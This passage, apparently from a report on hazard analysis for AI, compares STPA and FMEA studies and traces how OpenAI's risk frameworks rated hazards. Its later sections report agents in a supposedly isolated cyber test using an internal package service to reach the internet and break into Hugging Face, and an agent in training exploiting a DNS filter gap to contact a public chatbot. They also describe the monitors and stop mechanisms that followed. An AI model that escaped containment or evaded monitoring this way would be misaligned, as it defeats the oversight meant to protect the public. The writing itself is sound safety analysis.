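The most interesting scenario for the applicant who took parental leave involves feedback. The developers retrain the tool each month on the recruiters' invitations. Recruiters read only the first 30 applications, and hers is number 200, so she gets no invitation and counts as unsuitable in the next round of training. The personnel manager sees that recruiters invite most of the people at the top of the list and concludes that the tool works well. The CV reader, the ranking and the recruiters have all worked as the company intended. As a remedy, recruiters could read a random sample of low-ranked applications each month,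 without seeing the ranks, and tell the manager how many they would have invited.

STPA identifies hazards, causes and possible remedies but does not rate them. Sulaman and colleagues point out that it has no step for setting priorities. A company that needs a rating such as 2B has to use another method to get it.

### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Every group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of a collision. None of the systems used AI. Before each task, the students had two hours of training in the method. They then had two hours to list safety requirements for the software,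 such as "the doors must stay shut while the train is moving", and each group combined its members' lists into one report.

| Average per report | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA is more effective but slower, and both differences were statistically significant in their tests. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

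The paper calls the measure in the first row "recall", which normally means the share of correct answers found, but the study had no list of correct answers. The unrounded averages add up to 1, which suggests that each figure is one method's share of all three lists combined. A requirement that appeared in two lists apparently counted twice. A long list scores well on this measure even if some of its entries are trivial or wrong.

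STPA took 23% longer than FMEA, but the STPA reports had about 36% more requirements, so the students produced slightly more requirements per minute with STPA. They used 116 of the 120 minutes available for STPA, so some groups may have stopped because time ran out.

Although 21 people took part, the comparison rests on nine reports, three for each method, so one unusually productive group could noticeably shift an average. Each pairing of method and system produced only one report, so the study can't show whether STPA's lead would be the same for train doors as for aircraft. The participants were students with two hours of training, and their results don't show how specialists would perform. Prompts such as "too early" and "too late" may help a beginner more than an engineer with long experience of investigating accidents. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner acknowledge that students may not represent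 professionals and planned a further study with industry experts.

### Two analysts and one braking system

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does nothing. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, with 20 years of industry experience, applied FMEA to the same documents without seeing the first set of results. The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21.

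By their matching, the two lists contain 30 distinct hazards: 11 in both, 11 only in the STPA list and 8 only in the FMEA list. They report 13 shared hazards because two broad STPA entries each cover two narrower FMEA entries. For example, only the STPA list included braking triggered by a false collision signal, while only the FMEA list included the driver being unable to take over the brakes and an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors.

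Leveson and her colleagues have argued that older methods such as FMEA miss hazards from software and from interactions between components. This comparison weakly supports that claim. Both analysts found many software hazards. Two of the hazards found only with STPA involved interactions between components, and none of those found only with FMEA did, but two is very few. STPA gave more detailed causes, such as a signal that arrives late. Neither method identified a human error, perhaps because the system requires so little from the driver.

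The study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst, because only one analyst used each method. The analyst with 20 years in industry might have found the same attacker if he had used STPA.

The FMEA scores also show how easily a rating can go wrong. Sulaman and colleagues define a detection scale that runs from 1, when reviewers will almost certainly miss a fault, to 5, when they will almost certainly catch it. In their worked example, a fault in the manual brake has a 20–39% chance of detection, which is a 2 on that scale, but they score it 4, as if the scale were reversed. Reversing it is sensible, since a fault that is hard to detect is more dangerous. But a second team that judged the fault the same way and followed the written definition would get a risk priority number of 40 instead of 80.

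### Two hospital teams with the same method

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) tested FMEA with two teams from different hospitals in the same English health trust. The teams had separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The study is not about AI, but it is the most direct test here of whether two teams agree. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), an essay for medical laboratories, gives the results of the comparison, which Shebl, Franklin and Barber first published in 2009.

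| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total of the risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | – |

The teams did not agree on which five failures were the most serious, so a hospital that spent its safety budget on the top-ranked failures would have spent it differently depending on which team it asked.

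The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the number of marked fish they catch a second time. Team 2 found 17 of the 50 failures on Team 1's list, or 34%. If it found 34% of all the failures that exist, there are

50 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 147

of them. The two lists together contain 50 + 50 − 17 = 83, so about 64 failures, or 44%, would be on neither. This assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. In reality both teams probably found the obvious ones, in which case the true number is higher. It also depends on the teams describing failures in similar detail.

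Shebl and colleagues looked at three years of ward incident reports involving the two drugs, 22 of which could be compared with the analyses. Nine of these (41%) described kinds of incident that neither team had listed. Seven of the nine involved an ordinary failure, in which a patient missed a dose.

The teams' ratings also differed from the incident reports. The teams mostly gave severities between 5 and 7 out of 10, while the matching incidents had caused no harm or minor harm. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, but the staff who reported the incidents expected them about once a year. Hospital staff don't report every incident, so the true frequencies may be closer to the teams' figures. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have pictured the worst outcome of each failure, whereas the people reporting an incident had seen what happened.

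Two teams are too few to show how much disagreement is normal, but other hospital research makes this disagreement look less like chance. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that members of the same team gave considerably different scores, and that the order of priorities depended on how the team combined those scores. They prefer a discussion that ends in an agreed score, because members then hear each other's reasons. A pharmacist quoted in Westgard QC's *Pop Quiz* warned that the scorers must stay the same throughout, or "things change dramatically".

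The two hospital teams used the same method, but both found only 17 of the 83 distinct failures (20%). The two analysts of the braking system used different methods, and both found 11 of the 30 hazards (37%). Drug treatment and brakes are too different for a strict comparison. But if the results depend this much on who does the analysis, a company may gain more from asking a second team than from looking for a better method.

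A second team takes more staff time, though. According to Westgard, Franklin, Shebl and Barber calculated that a typical FMEA in health care takes eight people eight 90-minute meetings, or 96 working hours. Lack of time can stop even the first analysis. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 topics and completed analyses of eight. They abandoned seven of the others because the participants had no time.

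### STPA at Google and in a government project

Google has tried STPA on its own software. In one case its engineers describe for USENIX, a program reduces the computing resources reserved for a service when the service isn't using them. Reducing them below what the service needs is an unsafe control action. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to how the program calculated the reduction and much less to the figures on current use that it received. In 2021 those figures were wrong for an important service. The program waited several weeks before making the cut so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received notice, and the cut caused a major outage.

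This illustrates well a feedback problem that a search for broken parts might miss. It is a weaker test of STPA, because Google published the analysis after the outage, when it was known where to look. The engineers also report that STPA has found hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems before they led to an outage, and that each analysis takes some weeks of an engineer's work. They do not say how many of those scenarios an ordinary design review would have found, or whether the systems analysed with STPA now fail less often than other systems.

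People need some teaching to use STPA. In Google's first course, each of the seven participants brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful comments. Google later aimed to have developers start the analysis themselves before an STPA expert joined them.

Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, describe a case in which a US government agency paid a talented team of engineers for several years to apply STPA to an important information system, with disappointing results. Auditors scored the work against each item in an industry standard for STPA, from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). Of 70 items, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and none scored 3; the other two did not apply. The team used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of its steps. The auditors blamed the lack of an experienced facilitator,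 formal training and a plan for carrying out the analysis.

The audit gives reason not to treat a completed STPA document as proof that a team performed STPA. But the standard only appeared in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start. Thomas also helped develop STPA, and Young created a version of it for security. They present the audit as a response to people who might have concluded that "STPA doesn't work". If poor execution explains every disappointing STPA, no result can count against the method. A fairer test would assign different methods to teams with equal training and time, then compare what they find.

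Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of training before a first project, far more than the Stuttgart students had. In their example of success, the US Air Force took one to two weeks to apply STPA before a flight test of an aircraft flown by AI.

### Interviews and worked examples on AI

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, interviewed 30 people who work on machine learning in industry about how they managed social and ethical risks and what they thought of FMEA and STPA. Existing practice was disjointed and inconsistent. The interviewees thought that either method could give it some structure but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. The hospital staff never found time for seven of their analyses, which suggests that this worry is realistic. The interviews recorded first reactions, so they show whether practitioners might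 accept the methods, but not whether the methods find the right hazards.

In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and several of the same colleagues applied FMEA and STPA themselves to text-to-image models, covering data preparation, the combination of the image model with other models, and use. They found many hazards outside the model, for instance in how development teams worked together. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried STPA on three more systems, ranging from a simple statistical model to a generative one, and found that STPA's steps needed only a few adaptations.

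These analyses partly answer Khlaaf, because the researchers found social and ethical hazards with both methods, including FMEA, though neither was designed for them. The analyses can't show how many hazards the researchers missed. To find that out, a second team would have to analyse the same AI system without seeing the first team's list, as the hospital teams did with antibiotics.

Organisations that assess AI often use a questionnaire instead of FMEA or STPA. Xia and colleagues' 2023 survey covers 16 frameworks from governments, companies and other organisations. Thirteen give assessors a procedure to follow, and three only describe what an assessment should cover. The assessments mostly depend on the subjective judgement of whoever fills them in. Xia and colleagues also write that it is unclear how well the frameworks assess and reduce risk. They collected the frameworks in November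 2022 and left out academic proposals, so their findings may not hold for newer methods.

### Bias in the people who rate

Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that ratings of AI risk tend to be too low. People are optimistic about their own projects, and a high rating can delay a launch or cost money. Assessors also *anchor*, meaning the first figure they hear pulls their later estimates towards it. The rating before mitigation in a hazard table could easily become an anchor, so an assessor who has just written 2B may default to 2C next, regardless of how well the mitigation works.

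Their remedy replaces the two big questions, how likely and how bad, with 64 smaller ones that an assessor can answer by checking facts. For the ranking tool, the assessor would look up whether anyone has tested it for bias, how varied the applicants are, how often similar incidents have happened, and whether this is a new kind of use, rather than guess how likely the tool is to discriminate. The answers add up to a score.

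Two assessors with the same documents should agree more often on whether a test took place than on a probability. But someone still has to decide how much a missing test adds to the score, and if the weights are wrong, all the assessors will get the same wrong score. Adding the scores can also hide one alarming answer among many reassuring ones.

Murphy and Matthews base their claim that people underestimate risk on general research into judgement and organisations. The hospital teams overestimated risk, at least by the standard of the incident reports. Whether people overestimate or underestimate risk may depend on who does the rating. A nurse who imagines a patient's kidneys failing has different reasons to exaggerate or play down a risk than a developer with a launch date. A company could test this cheaply by asking its developers and some outsiders to rate the same hazards separately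 and comparing the results before anyone discusses them.

### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA is tedious, so handing it to a language model is appealing. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to apply STPA to an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. ChatGPT was too unreliable without human help, but when the work was carefully divided between it and a human, the results could be better than those of human experts.

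In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues gave more of the work to the model but used an ordinary program to enforce completeness. The model proposes the losses, the hazards and the control structure. The program then creates a blank for every combination of command and kind of unsafe control action. The model has to fill each blank with an unsafe action or explain why none applies, so it can't skip combinations the way a tired human analyst might. With three commands and four kinds of unsafe control action, the job-applicant tool above would have 12 blanks.

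The blanks only help with commands that the model has listed. Tetteh and colleagues had five models analyse an emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and the automatic landing of a drone. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. With at most four unsafe actions per command, 183 requires at least 46 commands, while 45 could come from as few as 12. The models had therefore probably drawn control structures with very different levels of detail before they analysed any hazards. When four of the models repeated the work, the number of unsafe actions each one produced usually varied by no more than 12%.

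The measured agreement between two models depends on how their descriptions are matched. The program at first compared labels, so it reported total disagreement when two models gave the same controller different names. Tetteh and colleagues then had it match descriptions by the words they share. A further check, using software that compares meanings, found agreement 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most parts of the analysis. The studies of human analysts have the same weakness, because a person has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same hazard. When Sulaman and colleagues matched their two lists, the second researcher found a shared hazard that the first had overlooked.

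The models worked much more carefully when given specific rules for hazard analysis. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as citing a safety standard that doesn't exist, and graded the answers from 0 to 2. The average grade was 1.03 with no special instructions, 1.05 with a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with 21 specific rules. The grades measure habits such as admitting uncertainty and not inventing references, so an answer could earn full marks and still miss a hazard that later causes harm.

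The program can also hide missing analysis. One model, DeepSeek-V3, stopped partway through eight of its answers, and the program entered them as "not applicable". It kept a record that an auditor could find, but anyone who read only the table would think the eight items were harmless, when they had not been examined. Entering them as "not examined" would be safer.

The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much more capable. One result in the study suggests that newer models may do better at this analysis. When Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design, a pair of models that included the newer Claude Opus 4.8 identified all eight safeguards the researchers had derived for such tools (for example, keeping a log of every request), while a pair of older OpenAI models identified three.

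A stronger model may well find more hazards, but a longer list takes longer to check. Spending ten minutes on each of Claude Sonnet 4's 183 unsafe control actions would take about 30 hours per system, less than a third of the 96 hours for a typical hospital FMEA. This check would show how many of the 183 are real. To learn what the model missed, a team of people would have to analyse the same system without seeing the model's list.

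## How AI companies have rated risk before and after safeguards

In a 2022 analysis, OpenAI rated each hazard of a single product, Codex. It has since moved to grading whole models and has repeatedly revised its grading scheme. The part that records risk after mitigation has changed the most.

### The 2023 scorecard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers only catastrophic risk, defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or death or severe harm to many people. This excludes harms such as biased code and missed skin cancers. Testers grade a model in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research alone. The framework also has a fifth entry for "unknown unknowns".

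Each category has four levels, and each level describes something a model can do.

| Level | Cybersecurity | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers only with side tasks such as translation | As persuasive as a low-quality article |
| Medium | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by halving the time a key task takes | As persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece |
| High | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | As persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a country |
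| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in any software, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Can persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest |

OpenAI planned to run the same tests on two versions of each model. Testers would determine the pre-mitigation risk level using a version without safeguards, fine-tuned for the misuse in question and given the best prompts they knew. They would determine the post-mitigation level using the version with safeguards. They would repeat the tests during training, including whenever the effective computing power used to train the model more than doubled.

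The published scorecard is a mock-up with "X%" in place of results, but it shows the intended reasoning. In one entry, the model without safeguards completes some freelance jobs with help and the model with safeguards completes none, so the model autonomy rating drops from Medium to Low. The Codex table had no such comparison to support its change from 2B to 2C.

The two levels had different consequences.

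| Result | What OpenAI committed to |
|---|---|
| High or Critical in any category before mitigation | Tighten security so that nobody can steal the model and use it without its safeguards |
| Medium or lower in every category after mitigation | The company may release the model |
| High in any category after mitigation | The company may develop the model further but not release it |
| Critical in any category after mitigation | The company may do only work that makes the model safer |

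OpenAI gives the example of a newly trained model that is rated High for persuasion risk. The company secures the model against theft and holds back its release. Staff add safeguards until the model is rated Medium in tests, and an outside auditor confirms the result, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and can do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

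The post-mitigation test measures the effect of some safeguards better than others. If developers train a model to refuse requests for malware, it scores lower on a malware test. If they instead release the model only to vetted researchers, or watch for suspicious accounts, its score doesn't change, although the danger to the public has fallen. OpenAI named restricted access as a possible mitigation, but retesting the model can't show how much restricted access helps.

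OpenAI published its actual ratings in its system cards, which report on a model's tests and safeguards. The August 2024 card for GPT-4o rates the model Low for cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy, and Medium for persuasion. The persuasion rating was borderline. GPT-4o's political articles were no more persuasive overall than articles written by people, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. The card's scorecard gives only one rating per category, so it doesn't show what the safeguards changed.

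Commentators liked the idea of the framework more than its thresholds. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the company for deciding in advance how it must respond to each test result, and hopes for lower thresholds. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* also welcomes the framework but calls it very vague and says the Critical thresholds are too high, since a mistake at that level could be fatal. It adds that the framework only works if the company honours its spirit and doesn't game the measurements.

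### Capability thresholds replace the grades

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the scorecard. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies on two *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model needs specific safeguards. A model that reaches the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

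The company now tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must meet five criteria:

1. Someone can describe a plausible path to severe harm.
2. Testers can measure the ability behind it.
3. The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. The harm was not possible in that form with the tools of 2021.
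5. People would feel it at once, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

Persuasion did not meet OpenAI's criteria. The company now handles it by prohibiting political manipulation and investigating misuse, and argues that many of the remedies have to come from society as a whole. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research, partly because studying them fully requires classified information.

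The criteria make sense for choosing a few extreme dangers to test for, but they would be a poor way to choose the rows of a hazard table. The fourth alone would exclude most discrimination by software, because people could already automate it in 2021.

Two reports replaced the two columns. The *Capabilities Report* contains the results of automated tests. Each test has a preset score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can accept the results or ask for a slower study, such as a laboratory trial by outside experts. OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to bring out its abilities.

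The *Safeguards Report* resembles a hazard table. It lists the ways a planned release could lead to severe harm and matches each with its safeguards. It also covers how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains, and the limits of the evidence. For malicious users, OpenAI might try to support the claim, for example, that the model resists attempts to bypass its refusals, that monitors catch offenders before they do too much damage, or that the people with access can be trusted. For a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, one possible claim is that it has no access to any channel through which it could do so.

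Staff now assess the release as a whole and not just the model's answers, which fixes the weakness in the 2023 tests. Vetting users and monitoring accounts therefore count as safeguards. OpenAI similarly writes that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability.

The drawback is that the result has no rating. The group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI attaches no level or probability to that phrase. In 2023, an outsider could at least have checked whether a released model had a post-mitigation rating of Medium. Under the new rules, outsiders depend on OpenAI's published account of the safeguards, which the company may shorten or redact.

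OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no operational part in its work. The boundary between them indeed never decided a release, but a move from low to medium was an early warning. OpenAI issued its warning about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and declared another model Critical less than seven months later. With ability rising that fast, keeping the lower levels would have given outsiders more time to prepare.

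One clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. To use invented figures, if the rival's model led to 10 serious attacks a year and OpenAI's relaxed safeguards added half an attack, the 5% increase might not seem meaningful. But if ten developers reasoned the same way and each added half an attack, the increase would be 50%. British safety law has no equivalent clause, so an employer can't leave out a practicable guard just because the factory next door has none.

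OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind also uses thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. Neither company's 2025 policy gave a model separate grades before and after safeguards.

### Severity and probability return

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, but the new framework brings back several things the company had dropped a year earlier.

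It has three tiers of ability instead of two thresholds. In cybersecurity, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the old High and Critical, and Tier 1 restores a level below them. Persuasion has returned under the name "harmful manipulation", although OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. Another category is "loss of control", the inability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

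OpenAI now estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of the four categories, all except manipulation. It considers both when deciding whether to accept the residual risk, and it adds safety margins. It may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if its tests can't rule that out. The company must also write down why a risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The Codex weapons rating had no such conditions.

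OpenAI's section on accepting risk gives figures for severity but doesn't state how high a probability the company would tolerate. The risks it covers include those in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to losses of $1 billion, in a single incident.

| Scheme | Threshold for the worst harms |
|---|---|
| US military standard, category 1 | One death, or a loss of $10 million |
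| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or a loss of $1 billion, in one incident |
| Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars |

A threshold based only on severity has odd effects. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 60 people exceeds the threshold, though the expected number of deaths is only 0.06. A fault that is certain to kill 40 people falls below it. A chatbot whose advice kills 200 people in 200 separate incidents also falls below it. The figures are only part of OpenAI's definition, so the company could choose to include cases below the threshold, though it would not have to on the basis of the number alone.

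Khlaaf and Myers West accuse developers of replacing established safety methods with ill-defined alternatives, and of basing risk tolerances on a supposed arms race and speculative threats to human existence. They want democratic institutions to set those tolerances. The 50-death line partly meets this demand because it comes from California's law, which elected legislators passed. But OpenAI still decides how likely such an event may be before it has to hold back a model, which is the more important choice.

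Severity and probability also leave out whether anyone would notice the harm in time. This matters for loss of control, where OpenAI's second tier describes a model that can reliably evade detection. A company could add a third factor, *observability*, by grading likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection from 1 to 4 and multiplying:

score = likelihood × severity × difficulty of detection.

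Scores then run from 1 to 64. An agent that might secretly copy customer data could get 2 × 4 × 4 = 32. Better monitoring could lower the last factor to 2 and so halve the score to 16, even if the agent is just as likely to try. This is FMEA's risk priority number on a shorter scale, so Krisper's objection to multiplying ranks applies. The 64 possible combinations produce only 16 different scores. A rare, catastrophic and invisible harm (1 × 4 × 4) and a constant, trivial and invisible one (4 × 1 × 4) both score 16, the same as the agent with better monitoring. A company that used such a score would need to publish the three grades with it.

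### A Critical model and a break-in

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have Critical cyber capabilities under its rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirms the rating and describes Astra as the first model the company has placed at that level. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

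By then another model had already caused harm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how OpenAI was testing its models' cyber skills in July in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The models, running as agents that were meant to be isolated from one another, left messages on an internal service that supplied software packages, used that service to reach the internet, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

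A hazard table for this kind of work would need a row for the test itself, because the danger here arose while the company was measuring what its models could do. OpenAI's 2023 deployment rule assumed that harm comes mainly from released models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Engineers removed vulnerable shared services and redesigned the network so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet.

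OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training and testing with tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The ALARP test requires this kind of figure, which AI companies seldom publish.

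It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI reported on 18 August that some Astra training and testing met its strictest new requirements, while much of the rest remained paused. If those requirements count as the Critical standard, the company followed the rule. But in 2025 it also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and in August 2026 it was still promising a revision.

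### The September pause as a hazard row

An agent in training soon got around the new network's restrictions. On 20 September, while working on a search task with a stored copy of the web, it found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System (DNS), the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) had relied on the model having no route to the live internet, and on monitors noticing if it got out anyway.

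OpenAI stopped the run. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until 1 October. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was OpenAI's second halt in three months and that the company expects to need more.

The table below arranges the incident as a hazard row. "Not published" marks the cells for which OpenAI has released no entry.

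| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A gap in DNS filtering gives a model in training a route to the live internet |
| Trigger event | An agent on a search task finds the gap and contacts a public chatbot |
| Asset | Not published |
| Potential effects | Not published; the break-in at Hugging Face is one example of what a model can do online |
| Rating before mitigation | Not published |
| Mitigations at the time | A stored copy of the web, network filtering, monitoring |
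| Rating with those mitigations | Not published; the safety case assumed that the model had no live access |
| Mitigations added | Blocks in two independent layers of the network |
| Rating after the new mitigations | Not published |
| Verification | A check that the gap is closed, and further red teaming; pass marks not published |
| Person who accepted the remaining risk | Not published |

The severity would be hard to rate. An assessor who looked only at the outcome might choose category 4, because questions to a chatbot do little damage. Two escapes in one summer suggest level A for a year of training, which gives 4A, "acceptable with review" in the Codex scheme. An assessor who considered what a highly capable hacking model could do through the same gap might choose 1A, which means stop. OpenAI stopped, which fits the second rating better.

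The safety case made two assumptions, and only the one about internet access was plainly wrong. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later. One layer of protection failed and another worked, which is good evidence for using several. But OpenAI then took about two and a half hours to stop the run. If the alert was of the most serious kind, the team exceeded the 30-minute limit from August by roughly two hours.

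OpenAI has since built a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, and it also cuts off the most advanced models if the Control Room fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time people take to decide what to do before giving the order, which caused most of the delay in September. A drill that measured the time from the first alert to the last output would also test how quickly people make that decision.

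A quiet period would not prove much about the repair. Suppose escapes had continued at the summer's rate of two in three months. The chance of seeing none in the next two months would still be

e^(−2 × 2/3) ≈ 26%.

The company would need about four and a half months without an escape to bring that chance down to 5%, and by then it would probably be training different models. Deliberate attacks on the network produce evidence much faster, because testers can try thousands of routes in a day. OpenAI now has groups of its strongest models make such attacks continually. An outsider could judge the post-mitigation cell from the number of attempts, the number that succeeded and which models made them.

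### Safeguards by stage

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the pause, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind, though it regards a full safety case as a goal. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach from training to release.

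The November document divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for everyday work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, automatic filters and investigations after the event |

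The order depends on what developers know at each point. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. Research can also involve larger set-ups than public use, such as the 10,000 agents the company once assigned to a single mathematical problem, and nobody can check every action those agents take. Employees then use the model outside the isolated environment, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and before allowing it, staff replay records of earlier programming work to see how the new model behaves.

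A hazard table therefore needs at least three sets of ratings for one model. The DNS gap matters most during research, when isolation is the main protection. The risk that a model sends confidential messages to the wrong address arises during internal use, when the network no longer blocks the route. A single post-mitigation grade for Astra, of the kind used in 2023, would have hidden these differences. OpenAI could bring back grades and still keep the stages separate by publishing a severity, a probability range and the supporting test for each stage.

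### How outsiders grade the companies

Two outside evaluations show that other developers are far from doing this. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies with established risk management practice, using 65 criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none had set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept, and OpenAI's 2026 framework does not set one either.

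These scores measure the written frameworks, so they can't show whether a company with 35% causes less harm than one with 8%. A company that tested its models thoroughly but described the work in two sentences would score badly. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers more than companies' written policies. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five of six areas, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader range of tests and worked with various outside testers. The institute published the index in July, the same month that OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face.

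## Hazard records for medical AI, driverless cars and the EU's draft standard

Developers of frontier models largely decide for themselves what to record about a hazard and how much to publish. Makers of medical software and driverless cars have less freedom because their industries have standards for analysing hazards, and regulators can restrict a product if its maker has not controlled a hazard.

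### From hazard to harm in ISO 14971

Makers of medical devices usually manage risk under ISO 14971, an international standard that places a *hazardous situation* between the hazard and the harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance in which people, property or the environment are exposed to the hazard. The manufacturer also describes the sequence of events that leads from the hazard to the hazardous situation. This sequence corresponds to the trigger event in the Codex table.

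An *AI scribe*, for example, listens to a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note. The hazard is that the scribe can put false information about medicines into the note. Suppose a patient mentions a blood thinner she stopped taking last year, the scribe lists it as current, and the doctor signs the note without noticing. The hazardous situation begins at that point, because other clinicians now rely on a false record. Harm occurs if one of them renews the prescription and the patient bleeds.

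Manufacturers can then estimate two probabilities and multiply them. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. A doctor who checks the draft carefully lowers P1, while a pharmacist who questions an odd prescription lowers P2. The Codex table has a single letter for the whole path, so readers can't see which part a mitigation is supposed to improve. If manufacturers can't estimate the probability of harm, which is common with software, ISO 14971 requires them to list the possible consequences and consider these when evaluating and controlling the risk.

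### Hazard logs in England's health service

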